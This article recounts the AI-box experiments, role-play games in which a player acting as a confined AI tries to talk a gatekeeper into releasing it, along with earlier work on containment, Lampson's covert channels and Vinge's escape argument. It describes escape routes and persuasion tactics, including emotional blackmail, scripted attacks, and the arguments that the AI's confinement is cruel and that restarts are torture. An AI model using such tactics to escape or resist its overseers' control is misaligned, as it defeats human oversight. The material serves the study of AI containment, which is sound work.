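# The AI-box experiments and the question of whether a powerful AI can be kept contained

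## The proposal to keep an AI in a sealed computer

The AI-box experiments are role-playing games over text chat. One player plays an artificial intelligence locked inside a computer and tries to persuade the other, a gatekeeper with the power to release it, to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran the first one in March 2002. He wanted to settle an argument about a safety proposal that sounds like common sense. The proposal was that if nobody can tell in advance whether a powerful AI will be dangerous, its developers should build it on a sealed computer and keep it there until somebody can.

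In the simplest version of the proposal, the builders run the AI on isolated hardware, with no network connection and no machinery under its control. They leave one channel open, typically a terminal on which a person and the AI exchange typed messages, because without one they could neither learn about the AI nor use it. They question and watch the AI, and release it only when they know it is safe. This arrangement is usually called a box, meaning anything that cuts an AI off from the world except for a few controlled channels. Containment, also called boxing or confinement in older texts, is the wider practice of limiting what an AI can reach or affect, whatever its goals.

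The proposal appeals mainly because a sealed computer is supposed to contain an AI whatever its goals are. It is hard to give a machine goals that people would still endorse once it became very capable, and checking that the goals are right may be just as hard. Disconnecting a computer from a network is much easier. If containment works, the builders can survive getting the goals wrong on the first attempt.

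In some versions of the proposal, the AI is never released. An oracle AI stays confined permanently and only answers questions, and later academic proposals for containment often take this form. An oracle's gatekeeper has to guard it indefinitely, which matters for any argument about how long a person can keep refusing to let an AI out.

The dispute is about containing superintelligence, rather than something like a chess program. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". In 2002, Yudkowsky and his correspondents used "transhuman AI" to mean much the same thing. No such system existed then, so everyone in the early debate was reasoning about the behaviour of something they could not examine.

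### How an AI could get past a box

Containment could fail in at least three ways. In a technical breach, the AI reaches another machine without any human cooperation, by using a flaw in the software that isolates it or a physical effect that its builders overlooked. In persuasion, the technical safeguards hold, but the gatekeeper releases the AI after coming to think that release is right or profitable, or after giving in to a threat. In harm through answers, the AI stays isolated, but people act on its answers, with effects that they did not foresee. For instance, a company might ask a boxed AI for a chip design and manufacture the chip without understanding every part of it.

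A defence against one of these routes can be useless against the others. Better engineering makes a technical breach less likely but doesn't stop a gatekeeper who has been persuaded to let the AI out. A gatekeeper who can't be persuaded closes that route, but if he keeps passing the AI's designs to the factory, harm through its answers is as likely as before. Refusing to use any of the answers would prevent that harm too, but then there would be no reason to run the AI. The routes can also combine, as when an AI persuades a technician to attach a cable for an hour and then completes the escape itself. The AI-box games concern persuasion, so even a conclusive result from them would address only one part of the containment problem.

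### Leaks that nobody designed

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the technical side a careful treatment, though it had nothing to do with AI. Butler Lampson worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, at a time when many users shared one large computer, and his paper started from a commercial worry. Suppose a customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data. The operating system can keep the program away from files it doesn't need, but the program has to see the data it works on, and it might secretly pass that data to the program's owner. Confining the program, in Lampson's sense, means running it so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

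Some of the leaks he listed are obvious. The program can write the data to a file that its owner can read later, or send a message to another program that the owner controls. Others are less obvious, such as the customer's bill. The owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures.

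Lampson credited the strangest examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A confined program that can only read files can still make a file busy or free by opening or closing it, and an accomplice that repeatedly tries to open the same file can read "busy" as a one and "free" as a zero. Two more files serve as clock signals that show each side when the other is ready, so the pair can pass a stream of data of any length. In Fraser's other example, the confined program alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and an accomplice elsewhere on the machine detects the system speeding up and slowing down. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero. Lampson called such a path a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to carry information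 at all.

The simplest remedy would be total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer trust the operating system's core, that any untrusted program the confined one calls also be confined, and that the customer decide in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The system would then enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity to hide the signal. Where this was too inefficient, the customer could accept some leakage and limit its rate.

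Lampson was fairly hopeful that a program could be confined. He thought the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and argued that a trustworthy system was possible. He also conceded that there was unlikely to be any rigorous way of finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, which is a problem if the program looking for channels is cleverer than the people closing them. But Lampson's leaks mostly need an accomplice. Varying the load on a computer conveys nothing unless somebody outside is monitoring it, and a newly built AI has no owner waiting to decode its signals. It would first have to recruit someone or find a machine it could take over.

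The more serious limit is that Lampson's rules protect everyone except the caller, with whom the confined program is supposed to communicate. In an AI box the caller is the gatekeeper, or somebody who works with the gatekeeper, so even a flawless solution to Lampson's problem would not reduce the risk of persuasion or of harm through the AI's answers. Lampson noted that a program might fail to perform as advertised, saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and set the matter aside with the remark that a cheated customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence. That is reasonable for a billing program but much less reassuring when the customer is asking because he cannot work out the answer himself.

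### Advice from a faster mind

A machine might produce answers faster than its users could check them, and *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), a book mainly about molecular nanotechnology, estimated how fast such a machine could think. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, while experimental electronic switches of the time were a hundred million times faster, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. Drexler concluded that a brainlike electronic device would think about a million times faster than a brain, though he called the estimate crude. At that speed, it would do a human engineer's working year every ten seconds.

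Drexler separated technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds, and he thought technical AI might be easier to build. A purely technical AI would presumably be bad at persuading people, though its designs could still do damage. He wrote that social AI could pose a grave threat, and pointed to what terrorists and demagogues achieve with merely human intelligence. He thought some systems would eventually have both abilities. If people put one in charge of energy, materials and molecular manufacturing equipment, it would be a "genie machine" that produced whatever they asked for. He took the danger in the old stories about genies seriously, but he did not think anyone could avoid it by refusing to build AI, since a ban in one country would only give the lead to another.

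If nobody can prevent the machine, confining it looks like the obvious thing to do next. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, attributed this view to Drexler: people could surround superhuman devices with rules or physical confinement, examine their results, and use them safely. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, was addressing a symposium sponsored by NASA. He described Drexler's position as a more cautious version of an idea from the 1960s. The statistician I. J. Good had written that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (It is an odd proviso, since it has people learning how to control the machine from the machine.)

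Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical", and he argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment. You are shut in your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge was sure that over some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a master who spends one minute reading your message and typing a reply gives you nearly two years to plan the next one.

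The masters in this story never agree to a release, and may never discuss one. They follow advice that looks good but turns out to allow the escape. Vinge's objection is therefore about harm through answers, and a gatekeeper's firm resolve not to release the AI does not address it.

Vinge gave no example of such advice, and his conclusion depends on masters who act on suggestions they cannot fully check. Speed also does not supply information, so a prisoner with a narrow data link might spend a subjective century knowing very little about the people outside. Vinge partly conceded the point about speed. He called mere fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. But he expected "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better as well as faster, to be the more important case. The prisoner's advantage would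 then be larger and harder to estimate.

The masters could also slow the machine down or ration its answers, much as Lampson would have slowed a leaking program. Vinge did not discuss this, but his objection to the other half of Drexler's scheme, the rules built into the AI's mind, also applies here. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. Similarly, a throttled box may well contain the AI, but the project using it may lose to one that runs its AI without such limits. Because this argument depends on competition, it leaves open whether a single careful group could keep a single AI contained.

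### The argument on the mailing lists

By 2000 people were having this argument on email lists. The Extropians list was for transhumanists, who hope that technology will take people past their biological limits. SL4 was a smaller list that Yudkowsky had started for people who already took superintelligence seriously. For them the question of the box was practical, because it affected what to do first. Yudkowsky was working towards what he called Friendly AI, roughly an AI whose goals are good for humanity. If a box could hold an AI of unknown character, somebody could build the AI first and investigate its Friendliness afterwards; otherwise its goals had to be right before anyone switched it on.

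A short exchange on the Extropians list in October 2000 contains most of the arguments in the later debate. James Rogers argued that a controlled deployment was feasible because an AI has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else. He proposed hard limits on its resources until adequate safeguards were in place. He thought an AI under such limits would still be extraordinarily useful. Its early products could pay for a programme to move people off the Earth, so that they could watch from a safe distance when somebody removed the limits.

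Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, replied that there was a strong case against containing anything markedly smarter than its keepers. His only mention of technical escape was a joke about an AI hacking its way out with an LED and a ballpoint pen. He argued that the AI "could *convince* us to let it out". It could try many approaches, and one would probably work eventually, especially if it could plead with a wider and perhaps more easily manipulated public. He found it hard to picture a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up for good while it begged for a little access, such as a monitored connection or just a web browser. Its keepers could remove every means of communication, but they would then own "a giant space heater" and might as well switch it off.

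So the claim that persuasion defeats a box was circulating well over a year before the first game. Fabulich offered no evidence for his claim that "eventually, it would probably succeed", and he could hardly have had any. But the AI in his scenario has years to persuade an audience of millions, some of whom will think that imprisoning it is wrong. It asks for small concessions that each sound harmless, and it does not need one determined person to give way in a single conversation. Rogers's argument was about physics, which does not limit what a gatekeeper may come to believe.

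Yudkowsky defended a much bolder claim, that an AI could get control of the humans around it by manipulating their minds, whatever digital or physical precautions they took. *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), written a few months after the first game, says that various people had told him they would build an AI and not let it out until it convinced them that it was Friendly. This version of the proposal makes conversation with the AI the test for release, so an AI that is good at convincing people passes whether or not it is Friendly.

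Other people wanted to change the setup. In another post of July 2002, Yudkowsky mentioned two variants, one that sealed off a whole laboratory and one in which the AI learned about the outside world before being confined. He was replying to Colin Hales, who had suggested that an AI that understood its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never have been confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but thought such refinements wouldn't matter if someone could show that humans cannot keep the AI in.

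The objection Yudkowsky met most often was simpler. On his web page about the experiment, he attributed it to an unnamed speaker who sees no chance of being persuaded because, whatever the AI says, "I can always just say no." The objection has some force, since a gatekeeper can refuse without winning the debate or even following it. But the speaker also says he cannot imagine anything even a transhuman mind could say that would change his decision. A person's failure to think of such an argument is poor evidence about what a far more capable mind could think of.

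Neither side had a superintelligence to test this on, but they could test whether a person using only typed text could persuade someone who was sure they would refuse. The second speaker in the dialogue proposes this test, offering to play the AI and pay the gatekeeper ten dollars if he fails. In March 2002, Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in a chat with him.

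## The five games Yudkowsky played

Yudkowsky later set out the rules on a web page, along with the two claims in dispute. He claimed that a transhuman mind could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The gatekeeper claimed that he could not imagine anything such a mind could say that would make him release it.

A game between two people tests the gatekeeper's claim much better than it tests Yudkowsky's. If an ordinary human can talk his way out, the gatekeeper was wrong to think nothing could move him, and a far more capable mind would presumably do at least as well. If the human fails, a transhuman might still succeed. Yudkowsky still wrote in the mailing-list discussion that summer that a game in which the AI player could never win would have given "a fair answer". He was being generous, since the result would have applied only to human AI players.

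### The rules

The gatekeeper has to talk to the AI player for a minimum time that both agree on beforehand, which was two hours in the first games. He can't turn away from the terminal and listen to music instead. The minimum favours the AI player, because the gatekeeper might otherwise leave in the first minute. The AI player may also continue past the minimum for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. Even so, the gatekeeper's task is far easier than that of someone guarding a real oracle AI, who has to keep refusing for as long as it exists.

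The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real. His character can promise a trillion dollars, but the player himself can't promise even a hundred after the chat. Without this rule, a gatekeeper might release the AI only because the player had bribed him. The only real money in the game is the handicap, which the AI player pays if he fails to get out. The rule helps the gatekeeper, who knows that he will get ten dollars for keeping the AI in and nothing from any promise made in the story.

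The scope of this ban is less clear, because its wording can be read in two ways. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), several people guessed that he had won by arguing that a publicly reported release would make people take the dangers of AI seriously, so a gatekeeper who cared about humanity should let him out. One commenter objected that this argument would break the rule against "real-world considerations". Another thought the rule covered only benefits that the AI player arranges for the gatekeeper, not consequences that a release would have anyway.

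A release counts only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily decides to let the AI out. The AI player does not win by tricking him into typing "you are out" in reply to some other question, or by getting him to accept something that a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as the blueprint for a manufacturing device. One commenter imagined an AI that gives its gatekeeper a medical discovery that stops people dying. Once nine tenths of humanity have it in their bodies, it begins to kill them, and the AI asks to be let out. Someone replied that the gatekeeper had in effect released the AI when he agreed to use the discovery. That might well be true in reality, but under the rules he could still refuse and collect his money.

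This rule favours the gatekeeper because it makes persuasion the AI's only way to win. The AI cannot win by giving answers that cause harm, including the kind of helpful advice that freed Vinge's prisoner. Yudkowsky suspected that people who wanted a role-playing game with a fair chance for both sides would let the AI escape by planting a Trojan horse. He could not allow that in the experiment, because his claim was about taking over a mind.

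The gatekeeper may resist by any means he likes, a rule that strongly favours him. He can give good arguments or bad ones, refuse to be convinced, or drop out of character and say that there is no AI and he would like his ten dollars. A poster on the Something Awful forums, whom Yudkowsky later quoted, boasted that he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The rules would have allowed him to keep typing "No", but not to read other pages during the game.

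The gatekeeper can't get out of the conversation by asking for things that nobody can produce in a chat. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here is one", and both players have to assume that the AI has supplied it. The AI player also provides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI, because there is no AI to test and a gatekeeper who could invent the results would simply announce that the AI had turned out to be malevolent.

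The rule about test results still gives the AI player an advantage. Another 2008 commenter described a gatekeeper who asks for the AI's design papers and source code, takes a day off to study them, and learns from the AI player that everything looks clean. The commenter thought this could persuade him to let the AI out. Someone else replied that he would keep it in, because the AI might have faked the evidence. In the original proposal, the builders confine the AI so that they can examine whether it is safe, but in the game the AI player decides what the examination finds, although the gatekeeper can ignore it.

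The AI player also faces a single gatekeeper with full authority to release the AI, so the gatekeeper can't say that he must first consult a committee. This keeps the game to two people, and it suits the boast that one can always just say no, which is about one person's will. Whether it favours the AI player depends on the comparison. The AI would have a harder task than in the game if three people had to agree before anyone opened the box, but in a laboratory where any of a dozen technicians could open it, the AI could look for the weakest.

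If the players disagree about whether something breaks the rules, the gatekeeper decides. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper sends an email saying that he let the AI out. Michael Wiik, a member of the Extropians list, had called the idea ridiculous and asked what would happen if the AI player lied, starting with his agreement to the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the AI player could not break these rules without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting such consent "shows something in itself".

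That is a reasonable answer to the worry that one player might cheat the other, but it doesn't address the suspicion that the two players agreed on a story. The last important rule makes that suspicion harder for outsiders to check, because neither player may ever reveal anything about the game except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky kept the logs secret so that readers could not read them and decide that the same words would never have worked on them.

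### Ten dollars and twenty dollars

The first two gatekeepers had agreed with Yudkowsky only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum when they played. He wrote the protocol after the second game, drawing on both games, and published it on 6 July 2002 with a message to the Extropians list. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), as the message is titled, also links to four SL4 posts about the first game and three about the second.

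The protocol is therefore not proof of how either of these games was played. Its ban on real inducements and its requirement of a voluntary release describe how Yudkowsky thought a game should go, and he may have played both games that way, but no gatekeeper had yet agreed to them as rules. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he wrote that he "didn't bribe the other player, or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment". He was an interested party writing six years later, but his secrecy rule allows almost no other kind of evidence.

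According to the 2008 essay, the first game grew out of an argument Yudkowsky had already had many times, about isolating an AI. This time he went beyond his usual reply and offered to pretend to be the "brain in a box" himself. Russell could resolve beforehand to believe whatever he liked, as strongly as he liked, but he let Yudkowsky out.

David McFadzean, the second gatekeeper, was better known in the community. He knew about the first result but did not think it proved anything about him. In the essay's version of their exchange, Yudkowsky asked him whether he believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him to let it out. McFadzean considered this seriously and said he could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would persuade him. Yudkowsky apparently wanted that on record before he accepted the bet, because the dispute was about whether a transhuman AI could persuade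 a gatekeeper, not whether one particular human could. They played for twenty dollars in early July, and McFadzean let him out too.

The game with McFadzean took about four hours. When Hal Finney, another member of the list, marvelled that people with a firm commitment could change their minds in two, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that this game had run into overtime and that two hours was only the minimum time a gatekeeper had to listen. McFadzean could have closed the window after two hours and taken the money. He chose to continue for about two more, so he was free to leave during at least part of the persuasion.

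Finney was impressed, but he also raised what seems to me the best objection anyone made at the time. He wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. They said they were firmly committed, but what did they imagine would happen if they changed their minds, and why did they want to keep the AI in the box at all? A real guard would have reasons, and probably colleagues reminding him of them, but a player who has never worked out why his character should refuse has little reason to hold out except his pride and ten or twenty dollars.

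Finney suggested that other people should question the gatekeeper in public before a game and give him reasons to refuse. Publishing that conversation would show readers how firm he had been beforehand, even though the game itself stayed secret. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game. His 2008 account of the later games mentions no such interview. The first two games had already been played, so the evidence for those gatekeepers' resolve is largely Yudkowsky's own description. On his protocol page, which still lists only these two games, he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

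### Thousands of dollars

After the page appeared, people began to offer Yudkowsky much larger sums, and he played three more games. This is the whole series:

| Game | Gatekeeper | Date | Outside stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | AI player pays $10 if he is not released | Released |
| 2 | David McFadzean | July 2002 | AI player pays $20 if he is not released | Released after about four hours |
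| 3 | Carl Shulman | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars if he releases the AI | Released |
| 4 | Russell Wallace | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars if he releases the AI | Not released |
| 5 | D. Alex | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars if he releases the AI | Not released |

In the first two games, against Russell and McFadzean, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper a small prize, about the price of a meal, for not giving in. In the other three, a gatekeeper who gave in had to pay Yudkowsky. He gives the example of a $5,000 offer, which is 250 times what McFadzean gave up. Yudkowsky admits that the chance to win a substantial sum tempted him. Before playing, he checked that the gatekeepers could afford to lose.

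This arrangement departed from his written protocol, which allows no material stakes except the handicap that the AI player pays. A payment from the gatekeeper gives him another reason to refuse, so it makes a release more impressive rather than corrupting the result as a bribe would. But it also means the five games were not all played under the same rules.

The gatekeepers were different as well. Russell and McFadzean had both claimed that no words could make them release an AI. Yudkowsky thought the people who offered thousands of dollars were not sincerely convinced of that and were just curious. If he was right, a release in these games could not refute the gatekeeper's claim, because the gatekeeper had never really made it. A release would still have been remarkable, but it would have shown only that Yudkowsky could talk a curious person into paying him several thousand dollars.

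Yudkowsky persuaded Shulman to release him, then lost to Wallace and D. Alex. Shulman has since said that he intended to be indifferent to the money and wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums and one of the three played for large sums. This looks like a pattern, but the gatekeepers' beliefs changed along with the money.

Yudkowsky lost one of the games to Wallace, who had less reason than most to flatter him. According to a comment posted under Wallace's name, there were "no cheap tricks involved" and both players followed the spirit of the protocol as well as its letter. Ron Garret, a sceptical commenter on the forum LessWrong, quoted the comment and asked how anyone could know that Wallace had written it, or even that he existed. If the comment is genuine, it is good evidence that Yudkowsky kept to the rules in a game he badly wanted to win, though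 it can't establish what he did in the three he won.

### Why he stopped

Yudkowsky reported the last three games almost in passing, in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, an essay about how to approach problems that look hopeless. He used the games as his easiest example of something that people call impossible, and mentioned the losses near the end as a warning that such an effort can fail. He had never got round to adding the last three games to his web page, so some readers who knew of the two releases learned about the failures only from the essay.

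Yudkowsky stopped after the second loss. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose", he wrote. He had made what he called a desperate effort and lost anyway, and it wrecked him for that day and the next.

In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky complained that many readers assumed he had no ethics at all, then gave further reasons. He had wanted to run the original experiment partly because he thought he had an ability he could never test in real life. He couldn't tell whether he was making a sacrifice for his ethics by not using it or just overestimating himself. A game against a willing opponent seemed to let him try his hardest without wronging anyone. By the end he doubted that. He thought he was practising abilities he probably shouldn't practise. He also suspected that the gatekeepers had not given informed consent, because they had not really understood what they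 were agreeing to.

These remarks suggest, perhaps unintentionally, that he put some kind of personal pressure on the gatekeepers, at least in the later games. People don't normally need to give informed consent to hear an ordinary argument about AI policy, or give up arguing because it turns them into someone they dislike. The remarks don't show what the pressure was, or whether he used it on Russell and McFadzean.

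Yudkowsky has volunteered very little about his method. In 2008, after readers of the technology site Hacker News voted a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky" onto its front page, he felt obliged to offer what he called a hint, saying that he had used no especially clever trick and "just did it the hard way". The essay repeats this and rejects two popular guesses, that he had threatened to destroy the world once he got out or that he had offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. He wrote that a sensible person should realise the gatekeeper would probably just keep saying no.

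He also said that winning had never looked impossible to him, since a person who can't think of a convincing argument may still be convinced by one. This explains why Yudkowsky was willing to try, but not how anyone else could do it. Readers who wanted to know whether "the hard way" would work for other people had to find a gatekeeper and play the AI themselves.

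## Games played by others and the logs that were published

Several other people played the game, and a few won as the AI. The fullest record is in Tuxedage's three LessWrong posts from 2013, including *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He played the AI six times that year and got out three times. He refused to release his logs, but he reported the rules, the stakes and what the gatekeepers thought before and after, far more than Yudkowsky had reported. In 2015 another AI player won and published most of the log with the gatekeeper's consent, so readers could finally see an argument that had worked.

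### Six games by one player

Tuxedage lost his first game, in January 2013, to a gatekeeper called MixedNuts, who reportedly held out for six hours. Losing upset Tuxedage so much that he announced he would never play again. MixedNuts had expected a battle of wits, but wrote afterwards that this was entirely the wrong way to see the game and that it had been emotionally wrecking. Yet the loss convinced Tuxedage that winning as the AI was far easier than most people assumed, and he played again seven months later to prove it.

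The title of Tuxedage's next post refers to two wins, one of which he won as the gatekeeper. A player called Fjoelsvider thought an AI could easily escape and wanted to test this under Yudkowsky's rules. Halfway through, Tuxedage decided to argue that the AI ought to stay in its box, and Fjoelsvider conceded after an hour and twenty minutes.

By then Tuxedage had decided that Yudkowsky's rules gave the gatekeeper too many ways to avoid the conversation. A gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without considering it. Tuxedage also read the rules as letting the gatekeeper check Facebook during the game, although the original protocol already forbids turning attention elsewhere. His own version, which later players call the Tuxedage rules, bans both. It also requires the gatekeeper to reply to the AI player, who doesn't have to reply in return. Under these rules a gatekeeper can no longer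 just say no and think about something else, though Tuxedage thought the changes helped the AI only slightly.

Tuxedage first used these rules against SoundLogic, who had won every game he had played as gatekeeper. SoundLogic wanted to play because he could not imagine what argument might move him. He paid $20 for the game and stood to lose another $40. Tuxedage, who only played strangers, researched SoundLogic's ethics and views on AI. He then wrote a script of 30 or 40 lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail, and estimated how long each would take. He expected to have time for seven or eight at most, and planned to present them so quickly that SoundLogic could not think any of them through.

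Midway through the game, Tuxedage abandoned an approach that SoundLogic later told him had nearly worked, and improvised another. SoundLogic still let him out before Tuxedage had used the tactics he was saving for last. Afterward, Tuxedage spent almost as long making sure SoundLogic was all right as he had spent on the game. MixedNuts read the log and confirmed that Tuxedage had kept to the rules.

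When readers asked SoundLogic whether he still thought he had been right to release the AI, he was unsure at first and wanted to wait a week. After more thought, he decided that he no longer believed it. He denied that it had been a momentary lapse, since it had lasted quite a while, and suggested that Tuxedage had put him into a "let the AI out of the box phase". With a real AI, he would have changed his mind too late to keep it contained.

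The win attracted many challengers. Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders, partly to find out whether he had been skilful or just lucky. Each game cost $300 to play and $750 if he won, with the winnings going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He lost both games in September 2013.

One of the two, Alexei, had described the earlier results as "weak sauce" and gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning. Tuxedage gave himself 90%. Once he had money at stake, Alexei began to think seriously about how he could lose, and he noticed the rule that lets the AI player decide the facts of the story. Under that rule, an AI player could announce that its makers had taken extraordinary care over safety. Alexei and Tuxedage agreed that the gatekeeper would settle such facts instead. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it stayed locked up,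 Alexei could reply that nobody died in the story.

The game ended after exactly two and a half hours, when Alexei left for another commitment. He said he had come close to losing a couple of times, and he believed he would have lost without the rule change. Tuxedage thought he might have won with more time but mainly blamed himself for misreading Alexei's personality.

The other gatekeeper stayed anonymous and played for five hours. He had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, used their hints to guess which tactics to expect, and prepared some deceptions of his own. For a long time he steered the conversation towards subjects he knew he would not take seriously. Then Tuxedage got him to care personally about the discussion, and he recognised the tactic only just in time. He thought there was a large chance he would have given in without the hints. Alexei read this log and vouched for it.

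Tuxedage won two later games, one of them over Skype against a player called DEA7TH, bringing his record as the AI to three wins and three losses. The three gatekeepers whose forecasts he published had initially given him a 2% chance of winning or less, and he beat one of them. That is impressive, though his own forecasts of 90% against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper look just as badly calibrated as theirs.

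Yudkowsky had set out to refute the belief that not even a transhuman AI could persuade a gatekeeper, but none of these three gatekeepers held it. Before their games, SoundLogic gave a real oracle AI a 30% chance of persuading him, the anonymous gatekeeper gave it 50% and Alexei gave it 99%. Tuxedage wrote that he wasn't sure he had changed anything, because his gatekeepers already believed they could lose to an artificial general intelligence. They had underestimated how close another human could come to persuading them. SoundLogic and the anonymous gatekeeper had also assumed that other people were much easier to persuade, and put the oracle's chances against an average person at 70% and 80% respectively.

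### A win with a published log

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gives the clearest account of what happens in such a game. Pinkgothic spent much of their free time on text role-playing, had no training in psychology and knew little about AI risk. They expected to lose but thought it would be fun to try. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had role-played with pinkgothic for several years. They played for no money, under the Tuxedage rules, with a limit of two and a half hours.

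In 2002 Yudkowsky asked people to say so when they reported a role-played game, because role-players want both sides to have a fair chance. Pinkgothic and Tarwedge's game is an awkward case because they kept to the rules of the experiment but also cared about playing their characters well.

Tarwedge said beforehand that he didn't think the AI could win if the gatekeeper did his job properly, and that he wanted to test his own resolve. He gave pinkgothic a 0% chance of winning. He gave a real oracle AI a 25% chance against himself and an 80% chance against the average person. In the scenario they agreed on, he headed the project that had built the AI, and his competent staff had left him to decide whether it was a threat. Nobody knew whether the AI was friendly or how much computing power it could command.

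Pinkgothic prepared by drafting a sequence of arguments and moving into a closet with a lamp, some pillows and a bottle of Coke. The AI they played was supposed to be friendly towards humanity, but above all it wanted to get out because it found confinement unbearable. Pinkgothic meant to keep this argument for last, but out of nerves let a mild version slip near the start and thought the game was already lost. They later decided that the slip had helped, because the full argument then followed from what the AI had already said and didn't come as a shock.

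Tarwedge, meanwhile, was trying to use up the time. For about two hours he controlled the pace, asking question after question and treating the AI as an early prototype under evaluation. The AI kept reminding him that he had the right to release it, and said it would assume he was ethical unless he gave it evidence otherwise. He posed it ethical puzzles and tried to appear unethical. When it asked what it would need to deserve ethical respect, he replied that his ethics were irrelevant to the evaluation.

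These were good tactics, but to keep the AI busy, Tarwedge had to play the evaluator with some commitment. Pinkgothic thinks this made it hard for him to step out of character, which is the easiest way for a gatekeeper to refuse. Neither player noticed this drawback at the time.

In the last part of the game, pinkgothic finally got Tarwedge to discuss whether to release the AI. The AI argued that keeping a thinking being in something like sensory deprivation was cruel, and that confinement would gradually damage its ability to think and might make it useless to its keepers. They could avoid that by restarting it from a backup, but the AI then realised it could not know whether they had already done so. It begged Tarwedge to say that it was the first copy he had spoken to, and told him he might be a sadist who enjoyed watching it suffer. Pinkgothic was afraid he would seize on this, since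 he had often played sadistic characters, but he asked a few rather aimless questions and released the AI.

The argument is effective because the keeper's obvious remedy, restarting the AI, makes the moral complaint worse. A restart would restore the AI's performance, but it would also mean that he might be torturing it repeatedly and erasing its memory each time. The argument has no bearing, however, on whether the AI would be safe outside the box. Tarwedge could have agreed that the box was cruel and offered to improve it. Pinkgothic can think of many such alternatives at leisure but doubts being able to recall them under pressure. As pinkgothic understood his account, Tarwedge had either run out of reasons to refuse or could no longer recall them.

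The gatekeeper also forgot to check the clock. Pinkgothic had told him at the start that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18, and had invited him to point this out when the time came. He released it after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes after he could have claimed victory. The release probably still counts, because the usual rules let an AI player continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking.

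The log is incomplete. Pinkgothic forgot to record the conversation, and at 18:30 Tarwedge reported that Windows would restart his computer in thirteen minutes. He carried on by phone, and the two later reconstructed the missing part from memory. The restart was due less than forty minutes before he released the AI, so the gap falls somewhere in the period when he changed his mind, where the exact words matter most.

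A colleague of pinkgothic's from the LessWrong community, known as pixie, reviewed the game as a neutral third party. She worried about the agreed scenario because a gatekeeper who accepts that competent people built the AI has some reason to trust that it works as intended. She doubted that this had decided the outcome, and she accepted the win, but she and pinkgothic agreed that the rules should supply a neutral setting. Alexei had noticed the same weakness two years earlier.

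Pinkgothic, who also had doubts, felt like a fraud for several days and still thought they had won by luck, with an excellent argument that they had presented badly. They agreed with critics that the argument would not sway a pure consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results, but expected it to work on many other people. Tarwedge was more impressed, and after the game he raised his estimate of an oracle AI's chance of winning against him from 25% to 90%. He gave pinkgothic a 75% chance against the average person.

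Readers were divided. One wrote that he would never have done what Tarwedge did, but that somebody would as soon as an AI seemed sentient and not obviously evil. Another said he still didn't believe the result, then accepted that it looked genuine and that he was confused.

### What moved the gatekeepers

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes losing to a housemate called Ra, who knew Datawitch's character very well. Datawitch had brushed off Ra's challenge, believing it was impossible to lose. They played in separate rooms over the chat service Discord, with no money at stake and otherwise more or less by Yudkowsky's rules. The minimum was two hours, but the game lasted about four. Datawitch then typed the words that released the AI and lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked on the door.

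The log is secret, and datawitch does not say what argument worked. Datawitch thought Ra was only moderately charismatic and clever, and listed Ra's knowledge of the gatekeeper as one advantage that a real AI would share if it could read the person's private chats. Datawitch had been certain from the start that a real superintelligence could break out, but was surprised that an ordinary housemate could.

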